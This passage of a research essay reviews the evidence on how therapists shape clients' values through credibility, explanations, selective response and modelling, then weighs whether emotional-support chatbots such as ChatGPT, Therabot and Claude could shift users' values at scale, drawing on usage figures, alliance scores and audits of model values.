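Mira's therapist never told her to move out. If the therapist influenced her anyway, it was through ordinary parts of a session, such as asking questions and offering explanations. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen and tested some of them, but they have mostly measured what clients say during sessions or what they think of the counsellor, and hardly ever clients' values.

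### The counsellor's standing

In 1968 the counselling psychologist Stanley Strong proposed that counsellors influence clients in two stages. First, the client comes to see the counsellor as expert, attractive (meaning likeable) and trustworthy. Then, because of this, the client finds the counsellor more persuasive. Strong drew on laboratory research on persuasion. People feel uncomfortable when they hear something that contradicts their view, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing their mind or by deciding that the speaker is ill-informed. Deciding this is harder when the speaker has high standing.

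Years ago Mira's aunt told her that she was allowed to have her own life. Mira decided that her aunt, who has no children, didn't understand. In the fifth session Mira says, "If I left, it would mean I don't love them." The therapist asks, "Could you love them and live somewhere else?" This is more or less the aunt's point, but Mira thinks about it all week when it comes from a therapist who has a doctorate, remembers Mira's brother's name and has listened to the whole story.

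The first stage is well supported. Heppner and Claiborn's *Social Influence Research in Counseling* reviewed the studies published between 1981 and 1988. Credentials raised people's ratings of a counsellor's expertness, and responsive gestures such as nodding and leaning forward did the same in nearly all the studies. Real clients hardly seem to need such cues to rate a counsellor highly. In one study, their average ratings after a single session were between 71 and 73 on scales that run from 12 to 84. In another, a quarter of the clients gave very high ratings and then said they weren't quite sure about the counsellor yet.

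Clients may therefore respond at first to the role of professional helper more than to the person in it. *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* offers a reason based on John Bowlby's theory of how people seek safety in close relationships. People in distress long for support, and clients who believe a therapist can heal them see the therapist as "stronger and wiser" than themselves.

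Support for the second stage is weaker. LaCrosse (1980) found that clients' first impressions of their counsellor's expertness accounted for 31% of the variation in counselling outcomes. The link is strong, but hopeful clients may both think better of their counsellor and do better anyway. In an experiment by Ruppel and Kaul (1982), a trustworthy counsellor on videotape made viewers more inclined to follow some career-planning suggestions, but no more likely to do so.

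Standing may also matter less when people think hard about what they hear. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion, people who are motivated to think about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while others rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In one experiment that Heppner and Claiborn describe, the quality of a counsellor's recommendations made a difference, but the counsellor's credibility did not. Clients presumably think hard about direct advice on their own lives, so a therapist's standing might matter mainly in passing remarks that they don't stop to examine. Unintended influence also seems most likely to come from such remarks. But attitudes that change without much thought are less likely to last or to affect behaviour.

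### Explanations that carry values

Heppner and Claiborn trace the idea of therapy as social influence to *Persuasion and Healing*, a 1961 book by the psychiatrist Jerome Frank. Frank compared psychotherapy with religious healing and other ways of changing people's minds. In his account, people seek help when they are demoralized. Their "assumptive world", the beliefs and expectations through which they interpret events, no longer helps them cope. A socially recognized healer offers an explanation of the trouble and a procedure that follows from it. The explanation doesn't have to be true, but the client has to find it believable. It gives the client hope and a reason to try the procedure, and any improvement makes the explanation more convincing.

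A therapist can convey values by explaining a client's problem. Suppose Mira says that she shouts at her brother and then hates herself. One therapist replies, "You've looked after everyone for ten years, and nobody asks what you need." Another says, "Your family has never settled who looks after him, so it always lands on you." Both replies are kind and could explain why she sleeps badly and cries at work. The first suggests that Mira should give her own needs more weight, and the second that the family should share the work better. If she feels better, she has some reason to trust the explanation, and she may accept the value along with it.

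Berg argues that therapists cannot avoid influencing their clients' values, because each school of therapy rests on an "ethos", a set of assumptions about what makes treatment good or bad. Different schools therefore have different aims. If that is right, a therapist who never expresses a personal opinion still brings the values of their training into the therapy.

Some experiments fit Frank's account. Heppner and Claiborn describe three in which people had two counselling sessions for procrastination or negative emotions. Together with other research, these suggest that interpretations with quite different theoretical content work about equally well, and better than no interpretation. If so, clients benefit from having a new way to see the problem, and several different ways can help. However, the researchers measured outcomes such as procrastination and people's sense of control over their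 emotions, so the results don't show whether anyone adopted the values that an interpretation implied.

### Selective response

A therapist can't follow up everything a client says. Suppose a client, Mira, says, "I took my brother to his appointment, and on the way back I looked at a flat, just to see." The therapist leans forward and asks, "What was it like, looking at the flat?" They talk about the flat for ten minutes and never discuss the appointment. The next week, Mira starts by talking about flats. After two months, she has said a lot about living alone and little about her brother, and she may conclude from her own words that living alone matters to her.

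Four things have to happen for this to change Mira's values. The therapist must respond more warmly to some topics than to others. Mira must say more about a topic when the therapist takes it up. She must then start to raise it more often without the therapist's prompting. Finally, what she says in therapy must change what she cares about outside it.

Carl Rogers's work is the obvious place to look for selective response. He originally called client-centred therapy "non-directive". The behaviourist B. F. Skinner remarked that therapists like Rogers "insist that they are not exercising control at all" (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*).

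Charles Truax tested this in 1966, using excerpts from recordings of one of Rogers's long, successful cases. Raters scored the patient's statements on nine kinds of behaviour, such as showing insight or speaking in a style similar to Rogers's own. They also scored how much empathy, warmth and directiveness Rogers showed in reply. Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine kinds. Four of those five changed during therapy, compared with one of the four to which he responded evenly. Truax concluded that reinforcement happens even in client-centred therapy.

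The study is good evidence that a therapist who means to be non-directive can still respond selectively, but weaker evidence that this changed the patient. If the five changes had fallen at random among the nine kinds of behaviour, they would match the therapist's selective responses at least this well about one time in six. Patients who are getting better may also show more insight whatever the therapist does. None of the nine kinds was a value such as independence or duty.

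There is more evidence that clients say more about what the therapist takes up. *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy* (Caracena, 1963) analysed 72 recordings of early interviews at a university counselling centre. Clients who talked about wanting help or support tended to continue when the therapist took up the topic and to drop it when the therapist steered away. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. Clients disclosed slightly more after the therapist had shown empathy or asked an exploring question (a coefficient of .086 for each), though this may partly reflect therapists becoming more attentive when a client is about to open up.

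The evidence is much less clear on whether the tendency grows. Caracena distinguishes an immediate response from learning. Nearly anybody will say more when told "Tell me more about that," but this only shows that the request works at that moment. Learning would mean that the client becomes more likely to respond to such requests or to raise the topic unprompted. Caracena found no significant increase in either over the hour, although the trends were in the expected direction.

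Caracena makes the same objection to a well-known earlier study. Murray (1956) examined Rogers's published case of a client called Herbert Bryan and found that the kinds of statement Rogers mildly approved of became more common, while those he disapproved of became rarer. But Rogers's approvals also became more frequent. If each approval draws out one more remark of the same kind, and the therapist gives five approvals in the first session and fifteen in the last, such remarks will triple without the client having learned anything. The same objection might apply to the changes Truax reported.

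In laboratory experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters found that they could change what people talked about by murmuring "hm-hm" at the right moments. In one experiment that Caracena cites, schizophrenic patients talked more about feelings when they heard "um-hmm", and returned to the level of a control group once the murmuring stopped. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh (2018), in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, call this research somewhat naive in hindsight, because the experimenters decided in advance what would count as a reward, regardless of who gave it and to whom. They add that therapist and client influence each other. Mira may talk about flats because her therapist looks interested, and the therapist may look interested because Mira brightens whenever she mentions them.

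None of these studies measured whether talking about a topic changed a client's values. The closest evidence comes from the essay-writing experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, but those participants were told to argue for a value, and Mira was not.

Selective response could also explain why clients in Farson's study came to resemble therapists in general, if experienced therapists respond warmly to the same things. *Some Views on Effective Principles of Psychotherapy (1980)* opens with several writers' claim that therapists of different schools practice more alike as they gain experience.

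### Modelling and the choice of what to discuss

Clients can also learn from how a therapist behaves, which psychologists call modelling. Mira's therapist says at the end of a session, "I'm away the week of the 14th. I've been looking forward to the rest." Mira has rarely heard an adult in her family mention rest without apologizing for it. For the remark to affect her values, she has to notice it, take it as a sign of how sensible people live, try something similar and find that nothing bad happens.

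Therapists reveal a good deal about themselves without meaning to. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy gives the examples of a wedding band, a crucifix and a Star of David, and distinguishes showing values in this way from imposing them. Even so, a client who sees a wedding band and photographs of three children may guess what her therapist thinks of family. If she guesses wrong, she could move toward values that the therapist doesn't hold. A study of convergence would miss this influence, or even count it as movement away from the therapist.

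A therapist can also influence a client through the choice of what to discuss, without revealing anything or responding to anything in particular. When Mira says that she has signed a lease and can't tell her mother, one therapist asks, "What would an ordinary Tuesday in your own flat be like?" Another asks, "Who would be with your brother on Tuesdays?" Both questions are reasonable, and neither contains advice. But Mira can only weigh what comes to mind, and after several questions about the same side of her decision, she will picture that side more vividly than the other. If the same side keeps coming up when she thinks about work, money and friends, she may start to give it more weight in general, which would be a change in her value priorities and not just in her view about the flat. This last step is the doubtful one, because she could change her mind about the flat without changing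 her priorities.

### The gap between the two views

The research on similar pairs suggested that therapists might influence clients most when their values differ moderately, possibly because people reject views too far from their own. A client who puts her family first might consider "You might spend one evening a week on yourself," because it is a small departure from how she lives. If she heard "Your parents' problems aren't yours to solve" in the second session, a much larger departure, she might decide that this therapist doesn't understand families.

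A moderate gap could produce the most movement. In an example with invented numbers, Mira accepts half of the difference when the gap is tiny, and this share falls steadily to zero at a gap of four points. With a gap of *d*, she moves by *d* × 0.5 × (1 − *d*/4) points, which is about 0.4 at a gap of 1, 0.5 at 2, 0.4 at 3 and zero at 4. Kelly's finding on starting distance would fit the first half of this range, where movement grows with the gap.

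The three interpretation experiments tested roughly this idea, with mixed results. For procrastination, interpretations close to the client's own views worked slightly better. For negative emotions, more distant interpretations worked slightly better in one experiment, and there was essentially no difference in the other. Heppner and Claiborn tentatively conclude that a moderate gap may be best.

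They also describe an experiment that separates the effect of a difference in opinion from the effect of similarity between counsellor and viewer. People who watched a counselling videotape moved toward the counsellor's position whether or not the counsellor resembled them, but they were more confident in their new attitudes when the counsellor did not. One explanation is that people can attribute a similar person's agreement to shared values. Mira might be more convinced that she was right to stay if she heard it from a therapist who left home at eighteen than from a cousin who had never left.

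### The Gloria films

Some writers think that therapists influence values in every session, not just when a conflict arises. *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* argues this from 1960s training films in which Rogers, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls, who each founded a different school of therapy, hold a session with the same client, Gloria Szymanski. This lets viewers compare the three approaches with one client. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how people use language to exert power, and concludes that value conversion is integral to therapy and more common than existing research and ethical codes reflect.

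In her session with Rogers, Gloria, who is divorced, wants to know whether to tell her young daughter the truth about her relationships with men. Rogers declines to decide for her and keeps returning to whether she can accept herself. This can be read as respecting her choice, but also as making self-acceptance the standard for the decision, when another therapist might have started with what is good for the child.

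A reading like this can show that a therapist's words favour certain values, but not that the client adopted them, since nobody measured Gloria's values before and after each session. The paper itself concludes that there is less evidence that the conversions succeed. If value conversion means that a client adopts the therapist's values, the films support only the narrower claim that therapists keep inviting clients to see things in terms of certain values. The films also show only one client, in demonstration sessions with famous therapists who knew they were being filmed, and another analyst might read the same words differently.

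### Which mechanisms have direct support

Experiments should be able to settle what a close reading can't, but Heppner and Claiborn's main complaint about the research they reviewed is that "not much of it is about influence". Of the 56 studies in their review, 45 examined how people perceive counsellors. There was some overlap with the studies that included some measure of change in attitudes or symptoms. There were at least 31 of these, but 15 of them only asked people how they thought they would respond as clients, for example whether they would be willing to see the counsellor. In 37 of the 56 studies, participants never took part in an interview and instead read, heard or watched material that lasted about 12 minutes on average. Only seven studies followed real clients in counselling.

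The best-supported claims are that clients quickly come to see counsellors as expert and trustworthy, and that they talk more about the topics a therapist takes up. Researchers observed both with real clients. Truax found that even Rogers responded selectively, but studied only one case. The evidence for Frank's account is indirect, and the evidence on the initial gap is limited and inconsistent. The claims about modelling and the choice of what to discuss rest mainly on plausibility.

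No study described here tested whether any of these mechanisms changes a client's values, so it would be wrong to cite them as the explanation for the convergence findings. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign each client one of two lists of questions for the counsellor to work from, one mostly about independence and the other mostly about family. They would measure the clients' value priorities before counselling, just after it and some months later.

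## The argument from therapists to chatbots

Suppose Mira never sees a therapist. At one in the morning, after an argument with her mother, she tells ChatGPT that she has looked at a flat and feels like a traitor. The reply is warm, suggests why she might feel that way and ends with a question. She answers it, and over the next year she has many more conversations like this one. The argument that such conversations could change her values, and those of many other users, has four premises:

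1. Helpers can move the values of the people they help without intending to.
2. Chatbots that people use for emotional support share the features that give helpers this influence.
3. These chatbots express a fairly consistent set of values.
4. A few models serve very many people.

The conclusion is that users' values could move in one direction and grow more alike. The first can happen without the second, because people's values can all shift by the same amount and remain just as different from each other.

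The therapy studies support premise 1 only in a modest form. Some clients come to share more of the views that therapists commonly hold, but it is unclear how much of this their therapists cause. The argument's conclusion could also be supported without this premise, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot and test directly whether it changes their values. The therapy research is a reason to look for an effect in chatbot users, but it doesn't show how large any effect would be.

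Premise 4 is the easiest to check. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks a year, and sees each client 25 times, treats 48 clients a year and fewer than 2,000 in a forty-year career. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% use ChatGPT, about a quarter use Gemini, and about one in ten or fewer use each of Grok, Claude and Character.ai.

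Therapists also differ from one another, so any influence they have will shift clients' values partly in different directions. Farson's finding that clients came to resemble therapists in general suggests that this variety is limited, but a single model serving millions of people varies even less. A company can also change a model's behavior for all its users at once. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in tests on relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave excessively agreeable answers half as often as Opus 4.6.

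### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Premise 2 matters only if people bring their troubles to chatbots. The evidence on this comes from surveys of what people use chatbots for and from usage logs, which are companies' own records of conversations, sorted by topic using software. The two give very different figures because surveys count people, while logs mostly count conversations or messages.

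The surveys also differ in their questions and samples. Gottfried and colleagues asked about emotional support or advice, while an Elon University poll that Newsday describes covered any personal, emotional or social query. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study of people who already use generative AI.

Studies of chatbot logs also use different categories. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted "affective" conversations, in which people seek things like counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice. Its 2026 study counted requests for personal guidance, in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* uses the category "Expressing" for personal reflection, exploration and play. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI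 says* reports OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

| Kind of evidence | Source | Use | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Gottfried and colleagues | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% | All US adults |
| Survey | Gottfried and colleagues | The same | About 20% | US adults under 30 |
| Survey | Newsday | Personal, emotional or social queries | 27% | Americans |
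| Survey | Gawel | Emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health | Nearly a third | Adults who use generative AI |
| Survey | Gawel | The same | Almost half | Adults who use generative AI and are in severe distress |
| Log | Anthropic, 2025 | Affective conversations | 2.9% | 4,459,238 Claude conversations |
| Log | Anthropic, 2026 | Personal guidance | About 6% | About 639,000 Claude conversations, one per user |
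| Log | OpenAI | "Expressing" | 11% | ChatGPT usage |
| Log | EMARKETER | Signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a given week |

In the OpenAI data, messages about relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of the total.

The surveys and logs are compatible. About half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's 10% of adults is about 20% of chatbot users. Suppose 100 users each have 50 conversations a month, and for 20 of those users, five of the 50 are emotional. Then 20% of the users seek emotional support, but only 100 of the 5,000 conversations, or 2%, are emotional.

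None of these figures measures how many people have such conversations often and over a long period, which matters most for value drift. Pew's 10% includes people who tried it once. The attachment estimate may come closest, and 0.15% of a billion weekly users would be 1.5 million people. But Mira could discuss her family with a chatbot every week without showing any sign of attachment to it.

Small differences between surveys of AI use mean little. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% ever use a chatbot. Growth can hardly explain that gap, so much of it must come from differences in the surveys' samples or wording.

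Emotional use seems to be growing. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of posts in a large Reddit forum that mention using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. This figure comes from forum posts rather than usage logs or a survey, and people who post about ChatGPT aren't typical users. Some young people already use chatbots this way. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) takes its figure from Pew, and *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports almost one in five adolescents for a differently worded question.

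### The Therabot trial

In Strong's model, a counsellor's influence begins when the client sees the counsellor as expert, likeable and trustworthy. The most detailed evidence that people can see a chatbot in a similar way comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built using dialogues between expert therapists and patients.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use the app for four weeks, then could use it without prompts for another four. At both four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the Therabot group than on the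 waiting list for all three conditions. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in symptoms among participants with depression.

Of those who received Therabot, 95% used it. They sent 260 messages on average and spent 6.18 hours with it, nearly twice as long as four weekly sessions of 50 minutes. Heinz and colleagues give the period as four weeks, but the heaviest user was active on 60 days, so the averages may include the follow-up. In that case, the total is close to eight weekly sessions. Either way, these people spent about as much time with Therabot as a client spends with a weekly therapist, or more.

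Participants gave Therabot an average working alliance score of 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy. They rated its similarity to a real therapist at 4.90 on a seven-point scale. Dartmouth reports that participants trusted it about as much as they would a professional and treated it almost like a friend.

The trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, so a simple daily prompt to reflect on one's feelings might have produced some of the same benefit. It also measured symptoms, not values. If the researchers had given both groups a values questionnaire at the start and end, they would have had the randomized experiment on value change that therapy research lacks.

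### Do users see chatbots as they see therapists?

Other therapy chatbots get similar alliance scores. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* cites an average of 3.64 for the app Wysa. The study itself examined another app, Clare, whose users reported a strong bond within three to five days, especially if they were lonely. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* cites 3.36 for the app Woebot and about 3.8 for human therapy. The chatbot it studied, Pat, scored 4.10 after both four and eight weeks and 4.04 after twelve, so the alliance didn't fade as the novelty wore off.

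Users also rate chatbots' empathy highly. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a study by Kang and Hong in which users gave a GPT-4 chatbot about 8.7 out of 10 for empathy. However, even a simple chatbot may be able to earn high ratings. ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, imitated a therapist of Carl Rogers's school. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, remarked on "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding" (quoted in *When ELIZA meets therapists*). Premise 2 doesn't depend on whether the understanding is real, because the client's impression is what matters in Strong's model.

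These ratings come mostly from people who chose to use a chatbot and kept using it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of such people, found that more frequent users tended to report a stronger alliance (a correlation of 0.26). Frequent use might build the alliance, or people who feel no alliance might stop using chatbots. The general public is more sceptical. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Rainie and Anderson found that even among users of language models, 22% had felt manipulated.

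A good alliance also doesn't prove influence. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* tested a chatbot for relationship problems. After one session, users rated it 4.75 out of 6 for working alliance and 3.99 out of 5 for therapeutic skills, but only moderately for providing new perspectives. If a chatbot makes Mira feel understood but tells her little she hasn't already thought of, it may comfort her without changing her mind.

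Something like selective response might also occur with chatbots. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes an Oxford group's early results from roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. When Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. But Claude's warmth may be a response to the user's good mood.

### Differences that weaken the analogy

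Mira's therapist, who takes holidays and left home at eighteen, can influence her by example. ChatGPT has no family and no home to leave, so it can't do most of what psychologists call modelling. Mira also has less reason to worry about disappointing it. But because ChatGPT has nothing at stake in what she decides, she might see it as impartial, which could make its agreement more convincing.

Most chatbot conversations are also too short or scattered to resemble a course of therapy. Mira might ask on Monday how to word a message to her mother, on Wednesday about a rash and on Friday about a spreadsheet. A few replies about wording a message give a chatbot little opportunity to convey a value. In Anthropic's 2026 study, relationships accounted for 12% of the requests for guidance, or about 0.7% of all conversations in the sample.

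Users can also restart a conversation or switch to another model. A therapy client who dislikes what she hears has to object to the therapist's face, keep quiet or leave. Mira can instead ask for another answer or leave out the part about her brother. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Someone who keeps asking until she gets an answer she likes will probably keep her original values and hold them more firmly. Switching models exposes her to a different outlook only if the models' values differ, which depends on premise 3.

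Finally, a general assistant has no treatment plan. A therapist who decides in the second week that Mira needs to take her own wishes seriously can return to that theme for months, whether she talks about work, her brother or her sleep. ChatGPT mostly responds to what she types. Any steady influence on her would have to come from habits that appear in many unrelated replies, such as asking what she wants before what her family needs.

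### Differences that strengthen it

A therapist usually hears about an argument several days later, when the client has calmed down. A chatbot is available that night, when Mira may be readier to accept a new explanation of what happened. Dartmouth reports that people used Therabot during the night. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), which linked 187,093 conversations to users' depression scores, describes ChatGPT as "informal, always available support infrastructure".

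Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's figure that seven in ten conversations about healthcare take place outside normal clinic hours. If clinics are open 40 hours a week and people are awake for 112, about 64% of waking hours fall outside clinic hours. The figure therefore shows that people use chatbots when clinics are closed, but it is weak evidence that they save their health questions for those times.

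Therapy ends, often after a few months, and clients must then try out any new outlook on their families and friends without the therapist. People can keep using a chatbot indefinitely. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people were continuing companion-like use of ChatGPT for longer, and that these conversations were often about mental health. Russo and colleagues link this kind of repeated exposure to lasting change in values.

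A chatbot's memory can connect separate conversations. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that chatbots with long-term memory can encourage people to keep disclosing things about themselves. Suppose a chatbot suggests in March that Mira never learned to ask for anything, and repeats this in September when she complains about her manager. Mira now has one explanation for two parts of her life, much as she would from a therapist, even though nobody planned it. Memory could also have the opposite effect if the chatbot uses it to express Mira's own values back to her.

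A therapist can discuss a difficult case with a colleague, who may notice that the therapist has asked only about the flat and never about the brother. Therabot also had some oversight from staff, who intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. When Mira talks to ChatGPT at night, there is no colleague to consult, and she may not ask anyone else either. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people mentioned seeking other support, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others may have had support without mentioning it, but some told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

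A single conversation with a chatbot probably has less influence than a therapy session, but a user can have many more conversations. In an invented example, a therapist who moves a client's values by 0.01 of a scale point per session would move them by 0.3 points over 30 sessions. A chatbot with a fifth of that effect per conversation would move a user's values by 0.4 points over 200 conversations. These totals assume that the small changes add up. If each change fades before the next conversation, the user will end up with the same values she started with.

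### Therapy chatbots, companion apps and general assistants

Therapy chatbots such as Therabot and Wysa are the most like therapists. They follow a method and have good alliance scores, so premise 2 fits them well. Some of their influence on beliefs is intended, as in cognitive therapy with a human. But they reach far fewer people than ChatGPT. The large study of alliance with Woebot had 36,070 users, while ChatGPT has a billion, so these apps could change many individuals without much effect on a whole population.

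On companion apps, people talk to a character who acts as a friend or partner. The character can have an invented job, family and past, so users may have something to imitate after all. The bond may also be stronger, because it is why people use the app. But premise 3 is doubtful here. If one user chooses a devout grandmother and another a rebellious musician, their companions will probably express different values. In Pew's survey, 4% of US adults said they use chatbots for companionship.

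General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have by far the most users, but most people use them mainly for things other than therapy. The alliance scores above come almost entirely from therapy chatbots, so Therabot's score shouldn't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT's billion users.

The boundaries between the three aren't firm. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship, although the company says that Claude is not designed for emotional support. Mira may begin by asking for help with a tenancy agreement and be talking about her mother an hour later.

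### The premises still to settle

Premise 4 is secure for general assistants. Premise 2 is only partly secure. Many users trust chatbots and feel understood by them, but nothing so far shows that this changes their values. To test whether it does, experiments need to measure value priorities separately from attitudes and moral judgments, then measure them again weeks later to see whether any change lasts and builds up with repeated use.

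Premise 3 is also unsettled, and the direction of any change depends on it. If chatbots express much the same values in every conversation, their influence would move users' values in the same direction. If they mostly express the values each user already shows, Mira's conversations could make her more devoted to her family or more determined to leave, depending on what she typed first, and users could end up less alike.

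## Which values chatbots express, and when they mirror the user

How a chatbot weighs Mira's independence against her family depends on the text the model learned from, people's ratings of its answers, its developer's written principles, and instructions from the company that runs the service.

### Where a model's values come from

A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it English from the internet. If most of the advice to adult children in that collection is to live their own lives, the model will tend to give Mira the same advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) names self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts as likely sources of individualist advice. If that is right, chatbots may have learned some of their values from therapists.

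Next, people compare the model's answers and choose the better ones. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers highly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when most raters come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, the scores favour those societies' assumptions. Suppose one answer to Mira stresses her right to choose, another stresses her parents' needs, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Training then pushes the chatbot toward the first kind of answer for all users, including those who would have agreed with the other 40%.

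Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic has Claude use a list of principles to criticize and revise its own answers, then trains it on the results. Jeripity Venkata thinks principles about personal autonomy help explain why Claude's advice is individualist. But GPT-5.4, another company's model, scored slightly higher on individualism in the same study, so these principles are unlikely to be the main reason.

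A company that builds a service on a model can add instructions that users don't see. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how far written instructions can change the values that ten models express. They told each model to answer as a person who values or rejects something, either strongly or slightly. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models that shifted a lot in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly shifted when told to play someone who rejects the welfare of people close to them, and in one published example it declined the role. So the values that a companion app's character expresses depend partly on which model the company chose.

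### Audits against surveys of people

Many audits give models questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morality. In the three studies described here, the models' answers were mostly closest to those of people in Western countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a 2023 audit that collected 1,000 answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with answers from people in 65 nations. GPT-3.5 came closest to the United States and Uruguay, and more broadly to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an audit of five GPT models, whose answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to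 answer as a "typical person" gave answers similar to those from Catholic European countries, but their answers varied much less than people's do.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 questions from the survey. They scored the distance between a model's answer and a population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' ordinary answers in English were 0.31 to 0.37 away from the answers of the populations studied. Some distance is unavoidable when people disagree, because the model gives only one answer. For example, if 62% of people answer yes and 38% answer no, a model that answers yes is 0.38 away.

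Stating the user's country in the prompt did little to close the gap between the models' answers and those of people in that country. The gap shrank by about 2% for GPT-5.4, 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and grew slightly for the Chinese model Qwen3. When the researchers instead asked the models to predict how a person from that country would answer, the gap shrank by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. These two models can therefore predict other people's views better than their own answers to those people suggest.

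### Advice on family dilemmas

Mira would ask for advice, not for an opinion on a survey question. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas that each ended with "What should I do?" In one, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad, and the extended family says it is the eldest's duty to stay. The prompts varied in language and whether the user named a home country. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score, also from 1 to 5, based on World Values Survey answers from people in the user's country.

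On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest, at 1.85, for a newly married woman whose husband wants her to give up her career. The advice was clearly more deferential than the survey scores only on whether to challenge a manager. The overall lean is in the same direction as the temporary shift toward personal values that Rahman and colleagues found in people who had talked with a chatbot.

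The table shows five of the ten countries. The averages for the advice and the American gap were calculated from the paper's detailed figures.

| User's country | Average score of the advice | Gap from the survey score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Germany | 4.22 | +0.68 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| Japan | 3.68 | −0.43 |
| India | 3.04 | +0.82 |

Indian users got advice close to the middle of the scale, more than a point less individualist than the advice to Americans. So the models adapted to the user quite a lot, though not enough to match the survey scores. The advice was also more individualist than the views of Americans and Germans, which a Western lean alone can't explain. The models may be more individualist than Westerners, or the two scales may not match, because anyone answering "What should I do?" tends to talk about what the person asking wants. Replies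 from human counsellors to the same dilemmas would have helped to settle this.

Some of the survey scores look doubtful. For both marriage dilemmas, Americans score as slightly more collectivist (2.10) than Indians (2.39), so the survey question probably has little to do with arranged marriage. The study also has a single author, relied on machine translation, and used AI judges that agreed only moderately (a correlation of .575). The differences in advice between countries are more trustworthy than the gaps because they don't depend on the survey scores.

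### Whether questionnaire answers predict conversation

A common objection to audits is that a model's answers change with the wording of the question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that rephrasing survey questions or answer options made a significant difference in tests on several models. Researchers also introduce Schwartz's questionnaire in different ways. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses one version that tells the model to answer like "an individual reflecting on your current internal state", which invites it to play a person, and another that asks about the values typically associated with its responses.

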